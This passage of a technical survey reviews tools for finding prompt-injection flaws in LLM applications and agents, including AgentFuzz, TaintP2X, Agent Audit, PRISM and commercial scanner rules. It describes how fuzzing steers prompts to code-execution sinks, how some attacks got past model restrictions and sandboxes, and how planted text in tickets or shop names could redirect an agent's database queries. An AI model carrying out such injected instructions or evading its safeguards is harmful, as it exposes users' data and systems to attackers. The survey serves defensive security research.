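The first figure is uncertain because the 2023 version gives the same 0.7 ms for preloading. Either way, the delay is negligible compared with a model call, which takes seconds.

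Query rewriting would suit the ticket assistant. If the model writes a query for every customer's email address, the program replaces the customer table in the query with a smaller one that contains only the current customer's record. The model can still write any query, but it can read only that record from the customer table. The developer has to list the sensitive tables and the condition for each, so any table left off the list stays exposed.

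Preloading is weaker than the table suggests. It reduces the need to query personal data but does not prevent such queries, and a long record takes up space in the prompt.

The guard is the only one of the four that addresses falsified answers. It has no access to the database and only decides whether the results look like an attack. The team tested three designs on 60 hostile prompts from the analysts. GPT-3.5 detected 55% of the attacks when it was given only the results, 88% when it was also given the user's question, and 100% when it had to write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-4 detected 98%, 95% and 93% with the same three designs, a drop of about three prompts from first to last. Rebuff, an existing general-purpose detector, detected about 80%.

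The team put a small classifier in front of the guard, so the larger model examined only what the classifier passed. This cut the time for the 60 prompts from 147 to 64 seconds. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results that GPT-4 wrote, and in a larger test it caught 99.55% of 1,120 hostile prompts.

That last figure measures only how well the guard detects attacks like those it was designed around. The team enlarged the set by having a model generate more prompts, and nobody wrote prompts specifically to defeat the guard. The team call the guard a best-effort measure that a targeted attack might get past.

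LangShield leaves out a simpler protection from the 2023 version, a separate, read-only database account for the chatbot. The team dropped it because a developer has to set it up in the database, not in LangChain. It would be a sensible first step for the ticket assistant and would stop deletion even if the program's own checks failed. However, the team's implementation sets permissions for whole tables, so the account could still read every customer's record.

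### AgentFuzz: steering prompts towards a sink

The LLMSmith tests follow a fixed script, and the analysts in the SQL study had to think up their own prompts. *Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced AgentFuzz, a tool meant to make the search adaptive.

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. In greybox fuzzing, the tester also records which parts of the code each input reaches. Directed greybox fuzzing uses that record to steer new inputs towards a chosen place in the code. The method suits taint-style flaws because the sink is known in advance.

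Conventional fuzzers change an input by flipping bits or bytes, which would turn an English request into nonsense. In an agent, the request also has to make the model choose the right tool. The AgentFuzz team describe an agent with three tools, two for searching documents and one for searching the web. Only the document tool that checks permissions calls `eval`, which runs text as Python, and it does so only if its argument contains a particular label. A successful prompt must therefore make the model choose that tool and include the label in the argument.

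AgentFuzz first uses CodeQL, an established program for querying source code, to find each place where the agent calls a listed sink and trace the callers backwards, much as LLMSmith does. In the example, the trace reaches only the tool's own search method, because the program calls tools indirectly, by the name in the model's reply. LLMSmith would be left with a gap in the call chain, but AgentFuzz can still use the fragment because the names in it describe what the tool is for. It gives these names to a language model, which infers the tool's purpose and writes an ordinary request that should trigger it. This request is the seed from which AgentFuzz later produces variations.

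AgentFuzz then sends the seed to the running agent, records which functions the agent calls, and gives the seed a score:

F = αS + βD − P

S is the semantic score, from 0 to 10. A language model judges how closely the names of the functions that ran match those in the call chain. D is the distance score. With the team's settings, it is 1/x, where x is the length of the shortest route through the control-flow graph to the sink from any function that ran. If there is no route, D is zero. P is a penalty that grows each time AgentFuzz selects the same seed or another seed from the same chain, so that the search does not get stuck.

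The team set α and β to 0.5. The semantic part can then contribute up to 5 points, but the distance part no more than 0.5 when x is at least 1, so in practice the search mostly follows a language model's judgement. Each selection lowers a seed's score by 0.3 points. A seed that made the agent use a closely related tool might have a semantic score of 8 and no known route to the sink. It would start with 4 points and drop to 2.5 after five selections, which would put it below a seed with a semantic score of 6 whose chain AgentFuzz had not yet tried.

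AgentFuzz takes the highest-scoring seed and changes it in one of two ways. A language model chooses between them based on how far the last run got.

If the agent uses the wrong tool, AgentFuzz has a model rewrite the request so that its meaning is closer to the intended tool. AgentFuzz also gives the model the earlier attempts and their scores, so it can avoid repeating mistakes.

If the agent used the right tool but its argument failed a condition in the code, AgentFuzz works out what the argument should have been. It uses concolic execution, which runs the tool with real values while also tracking each argument as an unknown, and passes the resulting conditions to a solver. In the example, the solver finds that the argument must contain the label. AgentFuzz then finds the longest piece of text shared by the argument and the original prompt, and replaces it in the prompt with the solved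 value.

This last step relies on the model copying part of the prompt into the tool's argument. If the model paraphrases the request or reduces it to a single choice, there may be no shared text to replace.

Once a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and checks whether that value arrives there. It monitors the sink directly, so it does not have to rely on the agent's replies.

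### What AgentFuzz found in 20 agents

The team tested 20 open-source agents that run as web services and have more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. Both AgentFuzz and the agents used GPT-4o. AgentFuzz identified 828 places where the agents call a sink, and the team allotted five minutes to each. The test took 69 hours of computing time, and model use cost at most about $7 per agent.

It reported 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 14 agents, and all 34 were real. A model may pass along a simple print command but refuse something worse, so the team also had to prove that an attacker could do damage. They replaced the harmless test value with a hostile one in each case, using the evasion techniques from LLMSmith, and every attack worked. Fourteen of the attacks needed wording that overcame the model's restrictions, and five needed to escape a sandbox. Developers had often relied on a prompt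 where they could have added a check in code. Microsoft's TaskWeaver, for instance, uses its prompt to instruct the model to reject requests with potential security risks.

The team removed parts of AgentFuzz one at a time to see which mattered. The tool found 19 vulnerabilities without the model-written seeds, 25 without any changes to the seeds, 26 with seeds chosen at random, and 27 with seeds chosen by the distance score alone. Distance to the sink, the usual guide in directed fuzzing, was hardly better than random choice here. The team had chosen the score's weights using some of the same agents, so the full version may do slightly worse on new ones.

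It is much less clear how many vulnerabilities AgentFuzz missed. The team could not find enough documented flaws with working demonstrations to build a test set, and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* did not offer its benchmark of 116 until a year later. Instead, the team manually inspected 83 of the calls that AgentFuzz had not reported. In 78, a user could not control what reached the sink, and in four, a sanitizer blocked anything harmful. The remaining call, in Devika, was a real vulnerability. AgentFuzz missed it because it only looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger, whereas Devika stores the hostile text during one message and uses it during the next.

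The team conclude that recall is high, but one miss in a sample of 83 is weak evidence for that. About 790 calls went unreported, and the same rate across all of them would mean roughly ten missed vulnerabilities and a recall near 77%. Because the sample contained only one miss, the true number of missed vulnerabilities could plausibly be anywhere from one to about fifty.

The team also report a recall of 97%, from a comparison with LLMSmith on the same agents. The comparison uses a list of 35 vulnerabilities, 34 of which AgentFuzz itself had found. LLMSmith found ten and raised 332 false alarms, a precision of 3%. In LLMSmith's own evaluation, 86% of chains proved correct. One reason for the gap is that LLMSmith was designed for frameworks, with a person to check each chain, and the comparison appears to count every unchecked chain as a report. Another is that its sink list contained only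 three functions, which caused 16 of its 25 misses, though anyone could lengthen the list. The other nine came from indirect calls, which are a more basic problem when searching for complete call chains in Python.

The same approach works for other kinds of harm if the tester can define what counts as a failure. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026) adapts directed greybox fuzzing to find flaws that let a prompt exhaust an agent's resources, and reports 36 of them in 16 of 20 agents.

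### Strong evidence, limited coverage

The three studies make different choices about where hostile text enters, how to trace it and what proves a vulnerability.

| Study | Source | Path | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | Input to a public framework function | A chain of function calls | A person exploits the function, or a deployed application runs the team's code |
| Pedro and colleagues | A chat message or a database record | Not traced in the code | The database runs the unwanted query, or the chatbot gives the planted answer |
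| AgentFuzz | A prompt sent to the agent's web service | A partial call chain and a record of what ran | A test value arrives at the sink |

A successful run is strong evidence because it includes everything that a static analyser has to approximate: the template, the model's reply, the code that interprets the reply, and any checks along the way. Such a run would have exposed Vanna's ineffective sanitizer. It also gives the developer a prompt that reproduces the problem.

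A failed attack is only weak evidence that an application is safe, because the attack might succeed with a different prompt, on another attempt or against a new version of the model. If Pedro and colleagues had relied on their automated attacker, they would have found only two of the 12 weaknesses that people demonstrated in applications using GPT-4. An attack that succeeds against one model also may not work against another.

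Running an application also takes work. For AgentFuzz, a person had to add monitoring code to every agent and specify where its prompts enter. The LLMSmith team lost a quarter of their sample because those applications did not work properly. This much work is manageable for 20 or 50 programs but not for the many thousands on GitHub. A static analyser can examine an application's code even if nobody has managed to install it.

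LLMSmith and AgentFuzz leave a further gap because they put hostile text only where a user would type it. Of the three studies, only the one on SQL planted text for someone else to retrieve. In the ticket assistant, AgentFuzz could reach the database call at line 9 by sending questions, but it would not file a hostile ticket for an employee to open.

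## What does static analysis find when model output is treated as untrusted?

A static analyser can cover thousands of programs without installing them, but it needs a rule for handling model calls, such as the one at line 5 of the ticket assistant. The simplest workable rule is to mark the model's reply as tainted, as if an attacker had typed it. The analyser then uses ordinary taint analysis to look for a path from the reply to a sink, without having to work out what happens inside the model.

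TaintP2X, by He et al., treats all model output as untrusted. It checks for the kinds of sinks that security tools have long looked for. Most of the new work is in recognising model calls and discarding the false alarms caused by distrusting all their output.

### How TaintP2X finds a path

The tool starts with a list of 97 functions that return model output. 49 are interfaces from model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and 48 belong to libraries that sit between an application and a provider, such as LangChain and LiteLLM. Two of the researchers searched independently and then merged their lists. They do not claim that the result is complete, and it will need updates as the libraries change.

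Many programs call these functions through a wrapper, which here means a function or class that the developer has written around the model call. The rest of the program might call only `LLMWrapper.chat`, which is not on any list. TaintP2X looks for wrappers in three steps:

1. It parses the code and finds each call to one of the 97 functions, even if the developer has imported the library under another name.
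2. It extracts the function or class around that call, along with the code it depends on.
3. It gives the extract to a language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judges whether the function returns model output. If so, TaintP2X adds the function to its sources.

At the other end are 236 sinks in five categories, which include code execution, database queries, file operations and network requests. To connect the two ends, TaintP2X uses Pysa, an open-source taint analyser for Python. It first works out how data moves within each function, then follows the call graph in both directions. Going forward, a function that receives model output from another function becomes tainted too. Going backward, a function that passes its own parameter to a sink makes its callers part of the route to that sink. TaintP2X then takes the intersection:

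I = S_f ∩ S_b

S_f is the set of functions that model output can reach, and S_b is the set of functions that can influence a sink.

Suppose the developer of the ticket assistant splits it into smaller functions. `assist` gets an SQL query from the model and passes it to `run_query`, which calls the database. `show_reply` displays the model's answers, and `nightly_cleanup` runs a fixed query. The analysis keeps `assist` and `run_query` because model output passes through them to a sink, the database call. It discards `show_reply`, which receives model output but doesn't lead to a sink, and `nightly_cleanup`, which reaches a sink but never receives model output.

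TaintP2X then checks each remaining function for an unbroken flow of data from source to sink, because a function could belong to both sets by receiving model output and separately running a fixed query.

### How it discards false alarms

TaintP2X then applies two checks to the paths it has found. The first is prompt controllability, meaning whether an outsider can affect the prompt. The tool gathers the variables, arguments and settings that go into the model call. If the prompt is all fixed text, an attacker cannot change it, so the tool drops the report. It would keep the report on the ticket assistant because the prompt contains `question` and `ticket`.

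TaintP2X's check is coarse because it does not determine which part of the prompt can affect which part of the reply, the question that Xu and colleagues raise. For example, a program that asks the model to rate a ticket's urgency from one to five also has a controllable prompt, although the ticket's author can do little with a single digit.

It is also unclear how the check treats text from third parties. He et al. first describe valid inputs as those a user controls, such as web inputs and function parameters, but later add "other dynamic sources". The difference matters for a program that summarises new tickets every hour without a user's question, because its only outside text comes from the people who file the tickets.

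The second check looks for an adequate sanitizer on the data-flow path, which is hard, as gpt-engineer shows. Its `ensure_prefix` function checks file paths before normalisation resolves any moves up to a parent directory, so an edit can still land outside the working directory.

An analyser that accepted any path check as a sanitizer would wrongly discard this report, because the code checks the path before normalising it. Discarding the report would be correct if the code normalised the path first. Safety depends on the order of the two operations, so an analyser can't determine it from a list of trusted function names alone.

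TaintP2X leaves this judgement to DeepSeek-V3. It divides the path into functions and has the model examine them one at a time, carrying forward the context from earlier functions. The prompts include known exploit patterns, evasion techniques and common causes of false alarms. The model can also search the code for missing context before it decides whether an attacker could exploit the whole path.

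To test these judgements, three security experts reviewed 100 randomly chosen paths. Their agreement with the model was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the team replaced DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude, the results were more than 96% consistent for finding wrappers and more than 91% consistent for reviewing paths. The choice of model therefore seems to matter little, though different models may share the same mistakes.

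### Was it better than the earlier tools?

On the 35 known vulnerabilities, He and colleagues credit TaintP2X with 27, LLMSmith with 17 and AgentFuzz with 7. These totals count a tool as missing a flaw even when it could not analyse the program or did not cover that type of flaw. The detailed results mark such cases with a dash, which makes it possible to leave them out:

| Type of flaw | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz | TaintP2X |
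|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | 17 of 22 | 3 of 4 | 18 of 22 |
| SQL injection | Could not analyse | 3 of 3 | 4 of 7 |
| File access | Could not analyse | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Web requests (SSRF) | Could not analyse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| All cases the tool could analyse | 17 of 22 | 7 of 12 | 27 of 35 |

LLMSmith looks only for code execution. Of the 22 code execution cases, TaintP2X found 18 and LLMSmith found 17. TaintP2X found three that LLMSmith missed, and LLMSmith found two that TaintP2X missed, so together they found 20. AgentFuzz found one of the remaining two, in AutoGPT.

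AgentFuzz needs a running agent, but most of the test cases are libraries, so it could run only 12 cases. It found seven of them. TaintP2X found ten of the same 12, including all four file flaws, but missed two that AgentFuzz found.

The test set may favor the older tools, because 17 of its 35 cases came from the published findings of LLMSmith and AgentFuzz. Even so, the table provides little evidence that TaintP2X traces code injection better than LLMSmith does. TaintP2X's advantage is that it handles several types of flaw, in libraries as well as applications, without running the code.

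The mistakes in the list of CVE numbers hardly change TaintP2X's detection rate. If the two entries for Vanna's chart flaw are counted as one and the misplaced RAGFlow entry is left out, it found 25 of 33 vulnerabilities, or 76%, compared with the published 77%.

### What it found on GitHub

In a larger test, He and colleagues collected 41,266 GitHub repositories that contained both a model client and a sensitive sink, and kept the 4,772 with at least 50 stars. TaintP2X reported 101 paths in 75 of these repositories (1.6%). Because the sample included only repositories with a sensitive sink, the share among all software that uses a model would probably be lower, unless TaintP2X missed many cases.

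Of the paths, 74 led to code or command execution, and 53 of those ended in Python's `exec` or a call that runs an external program. Another 15 ended in file operations, nine in web requests, two in email attachments and one in a database query. Finding only one database path is weak evidence that such flaws are rare, since TaintP2X missed three of the seven known SQL cases.

The team reported 40 of the issues to developers, who confirmed seven and fixed five. It did not report the rest, mainly because the project had already documented the problem, the impact was low, or the code was only a test or demonstration. Some of the 101 paths therefore pose no danger to a deployed program. The 33 unconfirmed reports are harder to interpret because maintainers may have disagreed with them or never answered.

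The best evidence on precision comes from an ablation study, in which the team ran TaintP2X with some of its parts switched off:

| Parts in use | Reports | Real | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taint analysis with the 97 listed functions | 218 | 79 | 139 | 36% |
| The same, plus wrapper discovery | 263 | 95 | 168 | 36% |
| The same, plus model review of each path | 132 | 85 | 47 | 64% |
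| The same, plus the prompt-controllability check | 114 | 78 | 36 | 68% |

With every part in use, 78 of 114 reports were real flaws, a precision of 68%. Wrapper discovery added 16 real flaws without lowering precision. Model review made the largest difference, removing 121 false alarms but also ten real flaws. The controllability check is harder to justify on these figures, because seven of the 18 additional reports it removed were real flaws.

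The counts of missed flaws do not match the rest of the table. He and colleagues report zero missed flaws for the version with model review and four for the complete tool. But the search with wrapper discovery had found 95 real flaws, and these two versions kept 85 and 78. That implies they discarded 10 and 17, unless the team reclassified some cases between runs. The filters kept 95% of the real flaws they received by the published count, but 82% by the count the table implies.

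The 78 also does not match the 101 paths in 75 repositories. The study may have used different units. The table appears to count repositories, because the reports and the programs without a report add up to 4,772 in each of the first two rows. If so, it counts 78 repositories with real flaws instead of 75. The 68% precision is still a useful estimate, but its second digit means little.

The team traced the false alarms to three causes. Some functions looked like model calls but were not. Some sinks were harmless in context, such as a call that starts a program without passing the command through a shell. Some programs had a run-time check, such as a list of permitted values, that the analysis did not account for.

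TaintP2X also has Pysa's limits. It handles only Python, and it can miss a path when a program looks up functions by name or loads modules at runtime. Agent frameworks often do this, so the graph may lack the call that connects the model's reply to the tool.

### Agent Audit: starting at the tool

One way around a missing call is to start the search after it. Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), in *AGENT AUDIT*, describe an analyser that recognises tool functions and treats their parameters as sources. A LangChain version of the ticket assistant might contain this tool:

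```
@tool
def query_db(sql):
    return cursor.execute(sql)
```

The `@tool` marker registers the function with the framework, and the model supplies `sql` when it requests the tool. Agent Audit recognises 12 such patterns across LangChain, CrewAI and custom frameworks. It only has to detect that `sql` reaches `cursor.execute`, without finding the model call or the framework code that connects that call to the function.

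Agent Audit also starts from the parameters of ordinary functions, from the data in web requests, and from the value that LangChain's `chain.invoke()` returns, which is model output. To keep so many sources from burying the developer in reports, it gives each finding a confidence score. A finding in a tool function starts at 0.90 and one in an ordinary function at 0.55. If the tool sees a sanitizer, it multiplies the score by 0.20. The final score determines what the developer sees:

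- 0.92 or more: a vulnerability that needs immediate action;
- 0.60 to 0.92: a probable problem;
- 0.30 to 0.60: information only;
- below 0.30: hidden as a likely false alarm.

On these weights alone, `query_db` would appear as a probable problem. With a sanitizer, its score would drop to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the finding would disappear. More than 20 other adjustments can raise or lower a score, and Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by experiment, so the scores are not probabilities.

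One of the recognised sanitizers is `isinstance()`, which checks a value's type. Checking in `query_db` whether `sql` is a string would be enough to hide the finding, if no other adjustment raised the score. The check would not stop any hostile queries, because they are all strings. TaintP2X's review was designed for this sort of problem, although it is slower and depends on a model's judgement.

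Agent Audit also follows data only within a single function. If `query_db` passed `sql` to a helper that contained the database call, the tool would lose the connection between `sql` and that call. The helper's parameter would still count as a source, but the finding would start at 0.55, the value for an ordinary function, and the tool would show it to the developer as information only.

Another drawback of starting at the tool is that the analyser cannot determine whether an attacker can influence the prompt, so it reports `query_db` even in a program whose prompts are entirely fixed. That may be the right result for a developer writing a tool for others to use in their own agents, because the developer doesn't know what those agents' prompts will contain.

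Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on their own benchmark of 22 samples containing 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised six false alarms, for a recall of 95% and a precision of 87%. Semgrep found 10 and Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes in Python, found 11, both without false alarms. Bandit's results add up to only 37 vulnerabilities, so its published recall of 29.7% would be 26.2% if it was tested on all 42.

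Much of the gap comes from flaws unrelated to prompt injection. Ten of the vulnerabilities are in configuration files for MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard that lets outside servers offer tools to a model, and another 12 are exposed passwords and keys. Semgrep found one of those 22. If the two groups do not overlap, it found nine of the remaining 20, while Agent Audit missed at most one. That difference is still large, but the researchers wrote both the rules and the test. Agent Audit found all 19 injection and code-execution flaws, but 19 is too few to predict how it would do on unfamiliar programs.

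Agent Audit has a clearer advantage in speed. It scanned about 22,000 lines in 0.87 seconds, compared with 5.94 seconds for Semgrep, so a team could run it on every code change.

### What mainstream analysers now support

Developers are more likely to use a commercial scanner, or one built into their code host, than a research tool. Several of these products now have rules for language models, but the rules cover different halves of the path. Some treat the prompt as a sink and report untrusted data that enters it. Others treat the model's output as a source and report when it reaches a dangerous operation. Only the second kind would flag line 9 of the ticket assistant.

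So far, GitHub has added rules to its analyser, CodeQL, for untrusted data entering the prompt. In February, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.24.1 improves Maven private registry support and improves query accuracy* (2026) announced an experimental Python query for prompt injection. In July, GitHub's *CodeQL 2.26.0 (2026-07-08)* (2026) added a JavaScript and TypeScript query that finds user-provided values in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. The July release also added prompt sinks for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Neither that release nor version 2.26.4, which GitHub (2026) announced in September, lists model output as a new source.

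The JavaScript query is in the default set for code scanning and also covers tool descriptions, which the model reads as part of its instructions. GitHub's *System prompt injection* recommends moving the user's text into a message with the "user" role or accepting only values from a fixed list. It classifies the problem as CWE-1427, which covers untrusted input in prompts, rather than CWE-1426, which covers the model's output.

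Moving the text is sensible advice for protecting the system prompt, but it would not fix the ticket assistant. Suppose a JavaScript version put `question` in the system prompt. Moving it to a user message would close the alert, but the model would still write an SQL query from the question, and the program would still run that query unchecked. A fixed list of permitted values would remove the danger from `question`, but an assistant that accepts free-form questions can't use one.

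Other products take the same approach. Psalm's *TaintedLlmPrompt* describes a warning that Psalm, a PHP analyser, gives when user-controlled input can reach a prompt. Developers can mark parameters of their own functions as prompt sinks, so the warning also works with wrappers. Datadog traces untrusted input to the model call. In its example, a web handler adds a visitor's question to a prompt and sends back the answer. The worst result there may be a misleading or unwanted answer, because the program does nothing else with the reply.

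AWS's *October 2025 change log* (2025) lists one Python rule for prompt injection and another for improper handling of model output. AWS's *April 2026 change log* (2026) describes the output rule as covering more than ten model providers and over 35 patterns of dangerous use, including `exec`, shell commands and database cursors. The rule is close to TaintP2X's basic idea. Snyk also treats model libraries from OpenAI, Hugging Face, Anthropic and Google as sources in all the languages it supports, and reports when their output reaches a sensitive function without passing through a sanitizer.

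It is less clear whether Semgrep treats model output as a source. Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues write that it does not, but Semgrep has since promoted 27 rules for AI applications, covering prompt injection, unrestricted tool use and unsafe ways of connecting a model to a program. Rules for unrestricted tool use could flag an agent with shell access without tracking any data from the model.

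GitHub also offers scanning by a language model, separately from CodeQL. According to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests*, its AI applications scanning feature checks applications and agents for risks such as indirect prompt injection. Developers have to enable this feature separately from the general AI Scan, whose findings cannot block a change.

If a team runs a prompt rule and an output rule on the same program, an alert from each does not establish a vulnerability. Both alerts could be correct for the urgency program, even though a stranger controls at most one digit there. To connect the alerts, an analyser has to estimate what can pass through the model from the prompt to the output.

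## Which parts of a prompt can reach the model's output?

An analyser needs a dataflow summary of the model call to connect an alert about the prompt with an alert about the output, but model calls lack one. Xu and colleagues try to supply it with a method called PRISM. In their formula for a model call, o = M(T[p₁, …, pₙ]), each value pᵢ fills a slot, called a placeholder, in the template T. PRISM gives each placeholder a yes-or-no label, reach(pᵢ), for whether the content of pᵢ shows in the output o. A taint analyser can then carry taint to the output only from the reachable placeholders.

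### A prompt with three placeholders

Suppose the ticket assistant belongs to an online marketplace and builds this prompt:

```
Seller:   {seller}
Ticket:   {ticket}
Question: {question}
Write one SQL query that answers the question.
```

Three people supply the values. A seller chose the shop name "Northgate Lamps", a customer wrote "Order 4417 has not arrived", and an employee typed "Where did we send this order?" The model returns `SELECT address FROM orders WHERE id = 4417`, and the program runs that query.

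The question determined what the query looks up, and the ticket supplied the order number. The shop name did not affect the query. An analyser that lets all taint through the model reports three flows to the database, including one from the shop name that did not occur in this call. If it lets no taint through, it reports nothing and misses the flows from the customer and the employee.

Across many programs, the false alarms from letting everything through become a serious burden. Xu and colleagues measured this approach with the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

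F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Letting everything through had an F1 score of 47.5% on the test set. Its recall is 100% by design, so its precision must have been about 31%, meaning roughly seven in ten reports were wrong.

The problem grows in agent programs, where each output is added to the next prompt along with its labels. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) call this "taint explosion" in *GIF*. The usual approach is still to assume that the output carries the combined labels of all the inputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes this assumption for now and describes how labels should propagate through a model as an open problem.

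### How much of a value survives, and in what form

PRISM does not look inside the model. It compares each inserted value with the output and estimates how much of the value survived. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, which treats a computation as a channel and measures how much information gets through. At one extreme, the output is the same whatever the input. At the other, it is an exact copy. Xu and colleagues divide this range into five levels:

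- L4, lexical preservation: the output repeats the wording. A question about the "GDP of France" gets an answer containing that phrase.
- L3, semantic preservation: the meaning survives in other words. "Fix the login bug" becomes "Resolve the authentication issue".
- L2, compression: a 500-word document becomes a two-sentence summary.
- L1, signal extraction: a product review becomes the number 4.
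- L0, blocked or absent: the output shows no trace of the value.

The second dimension is the form of the output, which can be natural language, a structured format such as JSON, or executable output such as code, SQL or a shell command. The same content can be harmless in one form and dangerous in another. For example, a program may immediately run an attacker's command if the model puts it into a tool call, but has no way to run it if the model only describes it in a sentence.

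In the marketplace example, the output is executable. The order number survives at L4 and the shop name is at L0. The question is harder to place on the scale because the model generated something new from it.

### From 25 labels to a yes or no

Xu and colleagues built their categories from real prompts, starting with PromptSet, a collection of Python applications on GitHub that call language models. A program-analysis agent found each model call, inferred a plausible value for each placeholder from the surrounding code, filled in the prompt and ran it. This produced 8,119 placeholder-output pairs.

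Two of the researchers derived 15 labels from the two dimensions. They then reviewed 200 random pairs and added ten labels for patterns that the first set did not cover well. Another round of review added none. The resulting 25 labels fall into eight groups:

| Group | Level | What happens to the value |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | L4 | The model copies phrases, fills slots with them or keeps key terms |
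| Rewrite | L3 | The model paraphrases, translates or changes the tone |
| Compression | L2 | The model summarises |
| Format and control | Any | The value affects the output's format or constrains the model's behaviour |
| Signal extraction | L1 | The model reduces the value to a decision, score or category |
| Generation | L1 to L4 | The model writes new text, code or commands based on the value |
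| Gating | L0 | The model lacks the context or ability to use the value, or refuses |
| Weak or none | L0 | The model ignores the value or relies mostly on common knowledge |

A placeholder can have several labels. Let L(p) be the set of labels for placeholder p, and N the set of labels that mean its content does not show in the output, such as "Ignored" and "Policy Refusal". The rule is then:

reach(p) is true if L(p) contains at least one label outside N.

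In the example, `ticket` would be labelled "Keyword Echo" and `question` "Code Snippet". Both labels are outside N, so both placeholders reach the output. `seller` would be labelled only "Ignored", so the analyser drops its taint. The analyser now reports two flows to the database, both of which occurred.

The rule discards most of the detail in the labels. In the program that stores an urgency rating, the ticket is at L1, which counts as reachable, so the false alarm remains. An analyst could use the label to give that report a low priority, but the yes-or-no answer is the same for a single digit and a copied shell command.

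### What soundness means here

A sound analysis never misses a flow that can occur. Xu and colleagues cannot prove this for a model whose workings they do not observe, so they show that PRISM is sound relative to its labelling. If the labels are right, the rule never drops a placeholder that influenced the output. This follows almost directly from the rule, which keeps the taint if even one label is outside N.

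The guarantee does not cover a wrong label. If a labeller overlooks a subtle influence and chooses "Ignored", PRISM drops a real flow. The guarantee also does not cover values other than the one in the recorded prompt, or a second run in which the model answers differently.

Xu and colleagues therefore checked the labels by experiment. Models from three families labelled the pairs, and their agreement was 0.77 on Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa. With human experts included, agreement was 0.72. The researchers also estimated a 0.09% chance that the next file would need a new label.

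These results show that the categories are clear and cover ordinary programs well. They are weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because several labellers can overlook the same influence. Broad categories such as "Content Expansion" also make coverage easy to achieve.

Each labeller also uses about 10,400 tokens, takes about 13 seconds and costs about four US cents per pair, according to *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author.

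### Does it improve the analysis?

On the taint-analysis test, PRISM reached an F1 of 81.7%, compared with 62.8% for the best competing method and 47.5% for letting everything through. The competing methods included asking a language model directly. The improvement held across models from four families.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of the remaining errors. The text reports 17 missed flows and 17 false alarms, but the best row of the results table implies about 7 and 39. With roughly 110 real flows in the set, the text's counts give recall and precision of about 85% each. The table's numbers give 94% recall and 73% precision, and only these produce an F1 of 81.7%. PRISM therefore probably misses fewer flows than the text suggests but raises more false alarms.

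Much of the improvement must come from something other than excluding placeholders that don't reach the output. In the Sightline study, only 12–14% of placeholders in open-source programs failed to reach it. If PRISM's test programs are similar, excluding all such placeholders would still leave most of the false alarms, because about 69% of the pairs were not real flows. An analyser also has to determine whether the output reaches the particular sink, which depends on the code after the model call.

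PRISM also helps with backward slicing, which finds all the code that can affect a chosen point in a program. Without a summary of the model call, a slicer has to keep the code that prepares every placeholder, but PRISM lets it leave out code that only feeds placeholders that don't affect the output. In files with such placeholders, this removed 23% of the lines on average, and a manual check found no real dependency among the removed lines. The average reduction across all files would be smaller, since many have nothing to remove.

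### The six OpenClaw flaws

Xu and colleagues also tested PRISM on six flaws in OpenClaw, using the code before and after each patch. PRISM flagged all six vulnerable versions and cleared all six patched ones, for an F1 of 100%. A tool that flagged every version would score 67%, because half the versions are vulnerable.

Six flaws are too few to establish a detection rate. A method that catches 70% of such flaws would still catch all six about 12% of the time. The paper describes all six as CVEs but gives CVE numbers for only two, including CVE-2026-22175, the bypass of OpenClaw's approval list.

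The result for the patched version of that flaw is puzzling because the patch gives the model no reason to treat the attacker's message differently. According to GitHub's advisory, the patch changed how OpenClaw decides whether a command already has approval. That check runs after the model has written the command, so a summary of the model call alone should be the same before and after the patch. Xu and colleagues, however, say the flows were cleared because the patches led the model to ignore or refuse the injected content. If the model happened to ignore the message in the patched run, that is weak evidence about the patch.

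### Does an ignored value stay ignored?

PRISM's labels for the 8,119 pairs come from plausible, ordinary values rather than ones an attacker would choose. In the marketplace example, "Northgate Lamps" has no effect on the query, so PRISM drops the taint on `seller`. But the seller could rename the shop to include an instruction to look up a different table. The template and code would be unchanged, and the analyser would already have ruled out the path.

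A change in the value will probably affect the model's output. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a model design that separates instructions from data, explains that a conventional model has to infer from context whether to carry out a piece of text or only process it. A shop name and an instruction in the same slot can therefore have very different effects.

Research on detecting attacks relies on this difference. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), the user's instruction is the main cause of a tool call in normal use, and untrusted content mostly supplies evidence and parameters. *CausalArmor* (2026) detects an attack by measuring how much the model's output depends on each piece of text, on the grounds that a successful injection has to override what the user wanted. If an attack works by giving a piece of text more influence than it normally has, a label based on normal use doesn't reliably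 show what that text can do.

In PRISM's taint-analysis test, reviewers judged whether each value could reach the sink if an attacker controlled it. They judged that it could in 4 of the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored" (13%). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

That figure may understate the risk, because a pair counts as reachable only if the output also gets to the sink. Some of the other 26 values may influence the output in a program that never puts it to dangerous use. Across the whole test set, about 31% of pairs were reachable, so if the label were uninformative, about nine of the 30 pairs would be reachable rather than four. The label seems to lower the risk but comes nowhere near ruling it out. Some of the four cases could also be labelling mistakes, which would be a different problem with the same consequence.

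The OpenClaw test does not settle the question, because its labels come from the attack text. It shows that PRISM can recognise an influence when given a working attack, but a developer scanning a new program doesn't have one. The slicing result is less affected, because ordinary values are what matter for understanding how a program normally behaves.

### The answer in Sightline

The PRISM paper does not directly answer this objection, but Sightline (Xu et al.) comes close. Sightline states that whether a model uses a placeholder depends on the values and on what the model generates, so it produces a separate summary for each recorded call instead of one that covers every future value.

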